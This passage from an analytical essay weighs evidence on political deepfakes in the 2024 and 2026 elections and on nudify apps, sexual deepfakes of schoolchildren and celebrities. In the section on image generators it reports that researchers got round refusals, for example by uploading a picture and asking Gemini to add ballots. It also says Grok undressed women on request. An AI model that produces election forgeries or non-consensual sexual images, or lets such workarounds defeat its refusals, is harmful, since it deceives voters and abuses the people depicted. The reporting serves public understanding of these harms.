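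They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. The most common use among these was campaigning. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 of the 78 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better campaign material, not to mislead voters. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out messages he typed. Journalists in Venezuela presented the news through AI avatars so that the government could not identify and punish them. The 39 cases also include some harmful errors, such as chatbots giving voters wrong answers about elections, which are not deepfakes in the usual sense.

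The other 39 cases were deceptive, but making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars each. Four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 political deceptions in a year of elections around the world. One video on the list turned out to involve a hired actor and no AI.

People who wanted to mislead voters mostly used older methods, which researchers call cheap fakes. Someone cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Someone else slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. According to figures collected in the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content in documented misinformation about the US election, about ten times as common in the files of one Indian fact-checker,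 and more than twenty times as common in Bangladesh.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also found few viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) counted 16 during the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The institute's researchers found no sign that any had changed a result, but they worried about confusion over what was real and about abuse of candidates.

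Like Deeptrace's count of pornographic videos, these counts can't include fakes that nobody has detected. The German Marshall Fund's list, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries, so a separate search found a number of the same order of magnitude. Kapoor and Narayanan also had to infer intent, and they were evaluating their own prediction.

Kapoor and Narayanan's price comparison has an implication for sexual deepfakes that they do not draw. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a political campaign, so removing that cost changes little in politics, but it is a lot of money to a fifteen-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate. Influence campaigns also struggle to reach an audience, while the fifteen-year-old is already in a group chat with the people whose opinion matters to the victim. If this is right, cheap generation should have increased intimate-image abuse much more than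 political deception, and a forecaster could have worked that out in 2018 by asking who was being held back by the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan do mention non-consensual images and child sexual abuse material as real dangers of AI, but their essay is about political misinformation and does not discuss them further.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, AI was common in American campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. It published its first count for the 2026 cycle in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October figures. *Political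 campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published nine days after the vote, summarises an article by Poynter, a journalism institute, that gives the latest total.

| Published in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | – | – |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
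| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 73% |
| 12 November | – | $187 million | 90% | – |

The Wesleyan researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in the ads they already tracked. The advertising firm AdImpact supplied the spending estimates. The researchers say their totals are certainly too low, because it is often impossible to tell whether an ad's makers used AI.

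Not all of the $187 million was spent on deepfakes. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the AI in these ads ranges from a substitute for stock footage of a handshake to the likeness of a candidate. The estimates also include the full amount spent on each ad, even if only a few seconds of it use AI footage. The total is modest by American standards. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising in Senate races alone at about $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October, more than three times what the project had found for AI ads in the entire cycle. The comparison with 2024 may somewhat exaggerate the growth, since the project described its AI count in May 2026 as a new line of analysis and may have searched less thoroughly before. Even so, the rise from $50,000 to $187 million would remain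 large after any plausible correction.

Republicans ran most of the ads. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept them because President Trump and other party leaders had outspokenly supported building AI infrastructure. Republicans themselves said the ads were cheaper and easier to make, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Some were full deepfakes, including one of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff that Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released in November 2025. The Express Tribune (2026) describes another early ad, a realistic video built around a candidate's years-old social media posts, with "AI-generated" in small type in a lower corner.

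Ads with AI disclaimers were not always the milder ones. An ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, disclosed its use of AI but still showed invented scenes with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). A viewer could know the scenes were artificial and still begin to associate the candidate with terrorism.

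### James Talarico and the question of persuasion

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026. Over several days that spring, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made videos mocking him. PolitiFact reports that in one, a lifelike Talarico proclaims that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him. Later his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which a deepfake of Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico, who went on to win the seat, replied that his opponents were lying about him and that he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation.

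In late November, National Public Radio published its verdict on the year, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). The story's summary cites Republican losses up and down the ballot and Republican strategists who said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. This is weak evidence that the ads didn't sway voters. Unlike an election result, an experiment could test the claim directly by showing an ad to randomly chosen voters, withholding it from others and comparing how the two groups intended to vote. A poll could at least establish who had seen the ads and what they believed about the candidate afterwards.

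The Republican defeat in Texas, for example, is very weak evidence about the effect of AI ads in particular. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, or the fakes might have helped him by annoying voters. Advertising of every kind also failed to beat him, despite the Republicans' large advantage in spending. In the two weeks to 11 October, sponsors spent $96 million on ads in the race, and only 27% of it supported Talarico. Outside groups paid for most of the advertising, while Paxton himself spent almost nothing on ads in September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

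The national result has the same problem. *Trump's midterm strategist outlines what Republicans need to change* (Sanders, 2026) reports that James Blair, who ran Trump's midterm strategy, insisted that tactics had almost no bearing on the outcome because the election was not close. Blair had an obvious interest in saying so, since the tactics were his, but he is right that an ad's effect is hard to detect in a landslide. Even an ad that moved one voter in a hundred, enough to decide a closer election, would not have had a noticeable effect on the 2026 result.

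Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy were more cautious before the vote. They found that the evidence then available did not establish whether openly artificial political content changes election outcomes, and suggested that campaigns might find it more useful for raising money and mobilising supporters than for winning people over. That still looks right. In the midterms, the party that relied most on AI ads lost heavily, which counts against any claim that such ads are overwhelmingly powerful but does not show that they had no effect.

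Opinion polls from 2026 measure worry about deepfakes much better than they measure persuasion. In a September survey of 1,568 likely voters for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 66% were very concerned that deepfakes could change how other people vote, but only 33% were very concerned about their own vote. Since the respondents are themselves among the voters that others worry about, many of them must either overestimate other people's gullibility or underestimate their own. If they mostly overestimate other people's, the fear that deepfakes will swing elections can persist through repeated elections even if nobody can identify a voter who was fooled.

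### What image generators would produce

The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested whether popular AI tools would help someone fake an election scandal. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the study, which ran from February to August 2026, and follow-up tests in October. The researchers began with text, using details from election deniers' profiles and social media feeds to try to get six chatbots to agree with false claims about the vote. All six consistently refused, though with some slips. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig a vote, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

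Every tool in the test produced convincing false images, video or audio, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Some refusals were easy to get around. When asked for a picture of a person tampering with ballots, the generator Runway showed ordinary mail instead, but Google's Gemini added the ballots when the researchers uploaded the picture and asked for them.

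By October, ChatGPT had improved and was answering these requests with cartoons. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. The tests show that a would-be forger had the means in 2026, but not how many people used them or how many voters saw the results. The 2018 forecasts were similarly based on what the technology could do.

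### Judging the forecasts by date

The prediction that people would make political deepfakes was wrong under the bet's terms in 2018, right but exaggerated in 2024, and plainly right by 2026. Anyone who said in 2018 that campaigns would one day use the technology routinely deserves credit. But forecasters mostly wrote about foreign agents and anonymous saboteurs, and few seem to have imagined that the typical maker would be an American party committee or a registered political group with its name on the ad.

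Whether the fakes deceived people is less clear in all three years. The Slovak recording probably fooled some voters in 2023. In 2024 half of the known cases were not meant to fool anyone. In 2026 about 73% of the AI ads carried no disclaimer, but that does not prove that viewers took them for real footage. Some campaign operatives told Axios that most voters could now tell the difference. Ridout thinks that even voters who recognise an AI ad may still absorb its false claim. That is plausible, so the forecasters' usual measure, how many people believe a fake before somebody debunks it, may have been the wrong one for political deepfakes as well as for sexual ones, including those of women in politics.

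No one has shown that a deepfake decided the winner of any election up to December 2026. Slovakia remains the strongest case, but the evidence there is thin. A deepfake could have changed a result without anyone being able to show it, because a small effect in a close race would be very hard to detect. Still, the record gives forecasters a low base rate.

In January 2025, after the 2024 elections had passed without the predicted disruption, the World Economic Forum's experts again ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. The repeated ranking is not clearly a mistake, because there are reasons other than deepfakes to worry about false information. But a forecast that stays the same after its first big test is one sign of amplification. The public was still worried in March 2026, when 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to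 spread misinformation about the midterms, according to a Marist University poll reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

Forecasters can reply that 2024 went well because people listened to them. Governments and companies did take many precautions. PolitiFact counts sixteen states that passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and the federal Election Assistance Commission gave local officials a toolkit for communicating with voters amid fabricated information. In the last weeks of the election, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about it. OpenAI also suspended the chatbot versions of Phillips and Kennedy, and the FCC's $6 million fine for the New Hampshire robocall gave others a good reason not to copy it.

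If these precautions prevented the harm, cheap fakes should still have caused it, because the precautions didn't cover them. A rule about AI doesn't stop someone from cutting the word "not" out of a speech, and cheap fakes far outnumbered deepfakes in 2024. If a convincing forgery could swing an election, someone could have made one for a few hundred dollars even before deepfakes existed. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that both kinds of fake had little effect because people seek out and accept false stories that fit what they already think, so a new forgery mostly reaches partisans whose votes are not in doubt. They add that this applies best to polarised countries with close races and well-matched parties, which leaves open whether a deepfake could do more in a young democracy with one dominant broadcaster.

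The 2026 midterms are a second test because several precautions had weakened by then. Federal law still had no rule on AI in political messages. The Express Tribune reports that Meta and X labelled some AI content but had replaced professional fact-checkers with user-written notes. Image generators complied with most of the Brennan Center researchers' requests, and AI ads ran in 34 states. The precautions failed to stop people from making political deepfakes, but no deepfake is known to have decided a race.

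The comparison is imperfect because more states had disclosure rules in 2026 than in 2024, and voters had heard two more years of warnings. In the political consultants' survey, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Fear of a backlash may have restrained some campaigns. The warnings may also have made voters more suspicious and so harder to fool, which vote totals cannot rule out. The narrower claim that laws, company policies and toolkits saved the 2024 elections looks weak. These measures may partly explain why there were so few deepfakes that year, but they explain much less of why those that appeared had so little visible effect.

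### Distrust and the liar's dividend

Another defence is that deepfakes damage politics gradually, by making people doubt everything they see, and that critics have missed this harm because no single election would reveal it. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found experts making this argument about the midterms. Ridout likewise told Rogelberg that voters are tempted to conclude they can no longer believe anything, which makes it hard to vote based on facts.

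Chesney and Citron pointed out in 2018 that once the public knows convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. They called this advantage the liar's dividend, and it doesn't require anyone to make a deepfake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was an AI fabrication. The crowd was real and numbered in the thousands.

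In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They gave people reports of politicians' scandals and, in some versions, the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but mostly did not when people could watch it on video. These results confirm that the liar's dividend exists, but they fit poorly with the deepfake version of it, in which people were supposed to have lost faith in video. The experiments predate the surge of AI video in 2026, so the result might be different now.

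For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick studied general distrust by showing a deepfake of Barack Obama to about 2,000 people in Britain. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. This supports the defence, but the experiment measured trust a few minutes after a single video, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts or adds up over years of campaigns. The New York University researchers also listed damage to public trust as a possible risk of AI political content, not as a measured effect.

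It is also hard to separate the effect of deepfakes from the effect of warnings about them. A voter who distrusts all recordings may never have seen a political deepfake, but has almost certainly read that they are everywhere. If so, some of the distrust comes from the forecasts. The suspicion that would have protected voters from fakes also lets politicians dismiss genuine recordings. More specific advice might avoid this problem. Ahmed, for instance, tells voters to be sceptical of photos and clips about voting that have no clear source, and to get information about casting a ballot from their local election office.

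Distrust is therefore the best supported of the political harms, though the measured effects are modest. Chesney and Citron listed loss of trust and the liar's dividend among the harms of deepfakes in 2018, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that people might stop believing what they saw, so both predictions have partly come true. Someone who predicted in 2023 only that deepfakes would decide elections cannot count later evidence of distrust as a successful forecast.

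## Nudify apps and the people they are used against

Sexual deepfakes grew from a hobby into a business while researchers waited for a deepfake to change an election. The first widely known nudify tool, DeepNude, appeared in June 2019 as a program for home computers. Its anonymous maker charged $50 for it and gave away a version that put a large watermark on the picture. It worked only on women because its maker had trained it only on images of women's bodies. Samantha Cole, who had first reported on the Reddit forum, wrote about DeepNude within days of its release. So many people then tried to download it that its servers failed. The maker withdrew it, saying the world was not ready, but copies kept circulating.

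DeepNude greatly widened the pool of possible victims because it needed only one photo and no skill. The Discord user in Chesney and Citron's article had needed about 380 photos.

In 2020 Sensity, formerly called Deeptrace, investigated a Telegram bot that did the same thing inside a chat. It reported in October that users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. In a poll of users by the bot's operators, 63% of respondents said they were mainly interested in women they knew in real life. Nearly all the victims in the company's 2019 count were entertainers, but that count covered only videos, so the two reports do not show that abusers had changed targets. Still, from October 2020 forecasters had access to published evidence that ordinary women were being targeted in large numbers.

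In the next large measurement, Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 24 million people had visited undressing websites in September 2023 alone, and that the number of links advertising such services on social media had risen by more than 2,400% since the start of that year (Fortune, 2023). Graphika concluded that the trade had moved from custom work on obscure forums to automated online businesses.

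The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) later found 181 such websites, with just over 40 million visitors a month. Part of the increase since 2023 comes from counting more sites, since Graphika had covered only 34 providers. Visits to the biggest sites are somewhat better evidence of growth. The San Francisco City Attorney's office counted more than 200 million visits to 16 sites in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). That is about 33 million visits a month, compared with about 54 million a month for the ten busiest sites on the institute's list in the winter of 2025–26. Neither figure measures how many images people made.

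### What an image costs and who gets paid

Most of these services give away between one and five images, so a teenager can make a first fake nude of a classmate for free. The services then sell credits or subscriptions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that images bought with credits cost 10 to 50 cents each and monthly plans cost about $10 to $20.

Outsiders do much of the marketing, earning commission on the customers they send. One service claims to have paid them $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40% of revenue. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million there. Graphika's Patane, in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, could not verify the claim but documented how these services are promoted. About 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated, posted more than 74,000 advertisements for a single service in eleven months, though hardly anyone responded to those Patane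 examined. Other promoters planted advertising files on university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's, because search engines tend to rank those sites highly.

Paid advertising is also common. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in 2025 (*Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*). It found at least 11,000 more in 2026, and more than half of the 2026 ads promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta (*Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*).

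Some of the ads came through GatherOne, one of Meta's partner agencies in China. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that GatherOne suspended new advertising accounts for nudify and face-swap services after Bloomberg asked about the ads. Meta says it takes aggressive steps against such apps.

Advertising is probably most useful to new services without regular customers. The ten busiest sites got less than 3% of their visits from display ads, and more than half of their visitors came directly. But one smaller service got 90% of its traffic from Facebook and Instagram, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*.

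Payment is the hardest part of the business, because banks and card companies can refuse to handle it. Many sites display the logos of familiar card companies. But when the institute's researchers followed payments on 28 sites, they found that some card options went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank may never learn what its customer bought.

A few large companies provide services to most of the nudify sites studied. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, served 104 of the institute's 181 sites. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 sites in a separate sample of 85, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The institute says it has no evidence that these companies know what their services support. Many of the sites also share owners. One of the busiest sites belongs to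 a business registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law.

A few large suppliers could disrupt much of the nudify app trade by refusing to serve the apps' operators, at least until the operators found other suppliers. A threat model of sexual deepfakes that includes only the abuser and the victim leaves out these companies, which have the most power to intervene.

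### Nudify apps in the app stores

Apple and Google both ban nudify apps, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of an American watchdog group, found dozens in their stores, and Apple removed 28. In April the project reported that both stores were running ads for such apps and suggesting search terms that led to more. It put the apps' downloads at 483 million and their revenue at $122 million.

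For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October 2026), Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. Its investigators searched the app stores, downloaded the first 15 apps from each search and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. In total, the accounts could get 135 apps that would undress the woman or put her into pornography. Parental controls did not prevent this, largely because both stores base age ratings on developers' own descriptions of their apps.

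The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals include all downloads and revenue from general-purpose apps for editing photos, swapping faces and making videos, so they don't measure abuse. The October total is also more than eleven times the April total. Abuse could hardly have grown that fast in six months, so the October searches most likely took in more popular apps. There is solid evidence that a 13-year-old could easily get the tools.

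Nudify apps are hard to separate from ordinary ones because an app's advertised purpose is a poor guide to what people can do with it. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps, most of which were marketed as harmless fun, and found that 109 would make a sexual deepfake, as Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports. Another 16 blocked some attempts but not all.

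Some developers hide the sexual feature. In November 2026 Wired and the European non-profit AI Forensics exposed a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as pet-portrait makers, language lessons and fitness tools. Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, explains that each app contacted a remote server after installation, and the server's response determined whether users saw the advertised feature or a generator of explicit images. People who came from a sexual ad on Facebook or Instagram could get the generator, while a reviewer at Apple would see only the pet portraits. Some templates depicted sexual assault, and hundreds of the ads contained AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the researchers traced the apps to Chinese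 developers and a company in Hong Kong.

The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) gives AI Forensics' more detailed figures in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. AI Forensics found records of 444 apps, though not all were on sale at once. On 11 September, 27 were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store. It also linked more than 84,000 ads since January to the network. The 27 Google apps had about 350,000 downloads, which is far fewer than 5.5 billion but much more closely connected to sexual deepfakes. That figure must still include some people who wanted a new hairstyle and never saw the hidden feature.

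### Removals and lawsuits

App stores mostly acted after outsiders asked questions. Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment on its October findings, the company banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and tightened its rules on hidden features. Apple later removed 19 apps in the network that Wired and AI Forensics had exposed, saying that the developers had swapped in pornographic content after passing review. Google had removed most of the network's apps from its own store before Wired contacted it. Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts, but similar ads and apps were still appearing as Wired finished its work.

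Removing an app from a store also does little about copies that people already have. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps kept working on its test phones after the stores removed them. Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, said many teenagers already know how to reach these services through websites and messaging apps, the Daily Herald reported.

David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, has been the most persistent public official in pursuing nudify sites. SFist's *SF City Attorney Sues the Websites That Are Cranking Out AI Deepfake* (2024) describes the lawsuit he filed in August 2024 as the first by a government against such sites. The idea came from his chief deputy, Yvonne Meré, who had read a newspaper story about boys using the tools on female classmates.

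By June 2025 ten sites had shut down, and one company had accepted a permanent ban and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). That penalty is small compared with the $2.6 million that one service claims to have paid its promoters. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that Chiu, the city attorney, had sued the operators of 22 services by February 2026.

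In July 2026 Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps, and accused them of aiding the sale of illegal material by hosting the apps, processing the payments and taking a share, according to TechSpot. He gave them 28 days, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). In May, a coalition of 55 civil society groups had asked state attorneys general to sue the app stores, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition.

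### Almendralejo

In September 2023, girls in Almendralejo, a town of about 30,000 people in south-western Spain, learned that boys were sharing fake nudes of them in WhatsApp groups. The boys had taken ordinary photos from the girls' Instagram accounts and run them through a nudify tool. More than 20 girls came forward, the youngest aged 11, and someone tried to extort money from one of the girls.

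The news spread quickly because one victim's mother, Miriam Al Adib, a gynaecologist with a large Instagram following, posted a video about what had happened and urged other girls to tell their parents. Families shared what they knew and went to the police, and newspapers across Spain and then abroad reported the story. Within days the Spanish data protection agency opened its own inquiry. In 2024 a youth court put 15 schoolchildren on probation for a year and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

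Al Adib was unusually effective at drawing attention to the case because she was a doctor used to talking about sex and the body in public, and she already had an audience. There is no reason to think the boys of Almendralejo were unusual. Other towns very likely had similar cases that nobody outside them heard about, though such cases are hard to count.

### South Korean schools

In South Korea, victims went to the police for years before sexual deepfakes drew national attention. From 2021, women connected to Seoul National University reported that someone was making sexual deepfakes of them and sharing the images on Telegram. Several police stations suspended their investigations, saying they could not identify Telegram users. Some victims began investigating the case themselves, and Won Eun-ji, an activist and journalist, spent about two years posing as a man online to get close to the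 main suspect. Police arrested the suspect in 2024.

That August the newspaper *Hankyoreh* reported on Telegram groups in which users traded sexual deepfakes of women they knew. Many of the groups were organised by school or university. Students compiled lists of the schools named in the groups, and the lists grew to include about 500 schools. On 27 August, within days of the first reports, President Yoon Suk Yeol told his cabinet to root out such crimes.

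Reports to the police rose sharply after the publicity. The national police recorded 297 cases of sexual deepfakes in the first seven months of 2024, about ten a week, then received 88 reports in four days at the end of August. The abuse could hardly have increased that much in a few weeks, so most of the rise must have come from people who now recognised a crime, or now expected the police to act. The numbers earlier in the year were low partly because the abuse had received little attention.

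The Seoul case is a clear example of attenuation, because victims complained to the police, several stations dropped their complaints, and protection came years later. The outcry also shows that alarm about sexual deepfakes can be amplified as rapidly as any election scare. Some of the alarm was exaggerated. Nobody had checked every school on the students' lists, and people often cited one Telegram channel's 220,000 members as if they were all Korean, although they came from many countries.

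### How many young people are affected

The best evidence on how common this abuse is comes from surveys of young people. In 2023 Thorn, an American organisation that works against child sexual abuse, asked 1,040 minors whether friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* reports that 11% believed this had happened and another 10% preferred not to say. From these answers, The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reported that between one in nine and one in five "knew of" such classmates. This overstates the findings, because a belief may rest on rumour and the one-in-five figure counts those who declined to answer as if they had said yes.

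Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a larger survey, asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about their direct experience. One in eight said they knew a victim of deepfake nudes and one in 17 said they had been one, according to FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns*. Only 2% admitted making such images.

UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) covers more of the world. With the anti-exploitation network ECPAT and Interpol, UNICEF surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries, using household samples designed to represent the whole country. In some countries, one in 25 said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, which is about 40 children in a sample of that size. UNICEF's headline figure of 1.2 million victims is an estimate that extends these national rates to all children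 who use the internet in the 11 countries, although UNICEF words it as if 1.2 million children had come forward.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2023 | 1,040 minors aged 9–17 | Friends or classmates making AI nudes of other children | 11% believed so |
| Thorn, 2025 | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | Having been a victim of a deepfake nude | 1 in 17 |
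| UNICEF, 2026 | About 1,000 aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Own images made into sexual deepfakes in the past year | Up to 1 in 25 |
| George Mason University | 557 American teenagers | Having been a victim of nudify tools | More than a third |

Steel's George Mason survey found far higher use than the others. More than half of its teenagers said they had used a nudify tool to create at least one image, compared with the 2% in Thorn's survey who admitted making deepfake nudes. Steel's question also covered images that teenagers made of themselves, which explains part of the gap. Differences in recruitment may explain more of it. Growth in use over a year or so seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

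UNICEF's estimate deserves the most weight, because its researchers drew samples meant to represent whole populations and asked about a fixed period. Thorn usually recruits from panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) warns that stigma may lead young people to under-report abuse, and that those with the worst experiences or the strictest homes may not take part at all. When the true rate is a few per cent, though, a small number of careless or joking answers can inflate the estimate considerably. No survey can count victims who do not know a fake of them exists.

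Even by the lower figures, the harm is common. One in 25 children in a single year is roughly one in every classroom. There is no comparable count of people harmed by political deepfakes, but WIRED's list of every known use of AI in the 2024 elections had 78 entries.

### What the images do to the people in them

Much of the best research on victims deals with intimate-image abuse in general. Clare McGlynn, Erika Rackley and colleagues interviewed 75 victims in Britain, Australia and New Zealand for a study published in 2021. Many said the abuse divided their lives into before and after. They also described the harm as unending, because they could never know who had seen the images or when someone might post them again. Some withdrew from friends, work and the internet. Most were victims of real images, so the findings may not apply fully to synthetic ones. But victims of fake images face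 the same uncertainty about who has seen a picture and where it will appear next.

Most young people consider deepfake nudes harmful. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 84% said the images hurt the person shown, citing mainly emotional damage and harm to reputation. The survey measured opinions rather than actual harm, but it suggests that young people who make these images of classmates understand the harm they cause.

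Many abusers intend to harm the people they depict. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied nearly 110,000 posts from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and early March 2026, when X users were also openly asking its chatbot Grok to undress women. Some people requested fakes of sisters, cousins and former girlfriends. One wanted to get a teacher fired, and another planned to post a fake nude of a woman in her group chat while she was emotionally unstable. Either plan could work without a wide audience, and the second could work even if nobody believed the picture was real. The researchers could study only public posts, which probably over-represent people who enjoy an audience, so the study provides little evidence about people who make fakes and keep them to themselves.

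### Why so little of this reaches the public

Shame keeps many victims from reporting. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* found that 62% of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of actual victims had done so. The 34% is imprecise because it comes from only about 70 victims, or one in 17 of the 1,200 people surveyed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people overestimate how readily they would speak up. Thorn's latest annual survey also found preteens less likely than in past years to tell anyone about a sexual experience online.

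The images also tend to circulate where outsiders cannot see them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that its monitoring largely misses WhatsApp conversations, Discord servers and private groups on Telegram, Facebook and Instagram, so the low numbers it recorded there reflect its limited access, not the amount of abuse. Meré told the Los Angeles Times that the pictures also carry no identifying marks, which makes it very hard to work out which website produced them. Police can easily set aside a complaint when neither the maker nor the company is known, as several stations in South Korea did.

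Journalists usually cannot name or picture a child victim, and they cannot show the image. These rules protect children, but they leave a reporter with a story about an unidentified girl at a school readers have never heard of. They can run a fake of a president at the top of the page. SFist points out that cases at schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Beverly Hills, California, got less press than the fake images of Taylor Swift, although one involved dozens of girls and the other 16.

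Schools deal with many cases themselves. American privacy law limits what they can disclose about individual pupils, and a head teacher may want to spare the victims, the accused and the school's reputation. A suspension is recorded in a school office, where crime statisticians and AI researchers won't look for it. The public learned about Westfield largely because a 14-year-old victim and her mother talked to reporters. In Beverly Hills, the school district was more open and announced that it had expelled five pupils.

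## Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, of women in politics, and by Grok

Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift began to spread on X on 24 January 2024 and got more press than the school cases in New Jersey and California. Counts of their views vary. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives more than 27 million views and 260,000 likes in the 19 hours before X suspended the account that posted them. AFP's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) gives 47 million views for a single image that stayed up for about 17 hours. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes The Verge's figure of 45 million. X can count the same person's view more than once, so the number of people who saw the images was lower than the number of views. Even the lowest figure is a fifth of the views that the four biggest sexual deepfake sites had collected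 in a year and a half by 2019.

X was slow to act on the deepfakes of Swift, despite her fame. One of the most widely seen images, posted by a verified user, stayed up for most of a day. The Daily Dot found posts with the images that had been online for at least six hours, and noted that "Taylor Swift AI" was trending on X, with links to the pictures. Her fans organised mass-reporting campaigns, which some of them credited with getting the images taken down. Over the weekend X blocked searches for her name.

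An amplification station in SARF normally passes on news of a hazard, but X's trending list passed on the hazard itself, because people who followed it to find out what had happened could see the pictures. The Verge reported that the images spread to more accounts as users discussed the first post. Talking about a sexual deepfake sends people to look for it, which spreads the harm in a way that talking about a chemical leak does not. Victims therefore have a reason to keep quiet that victims of most other hazards do not have.

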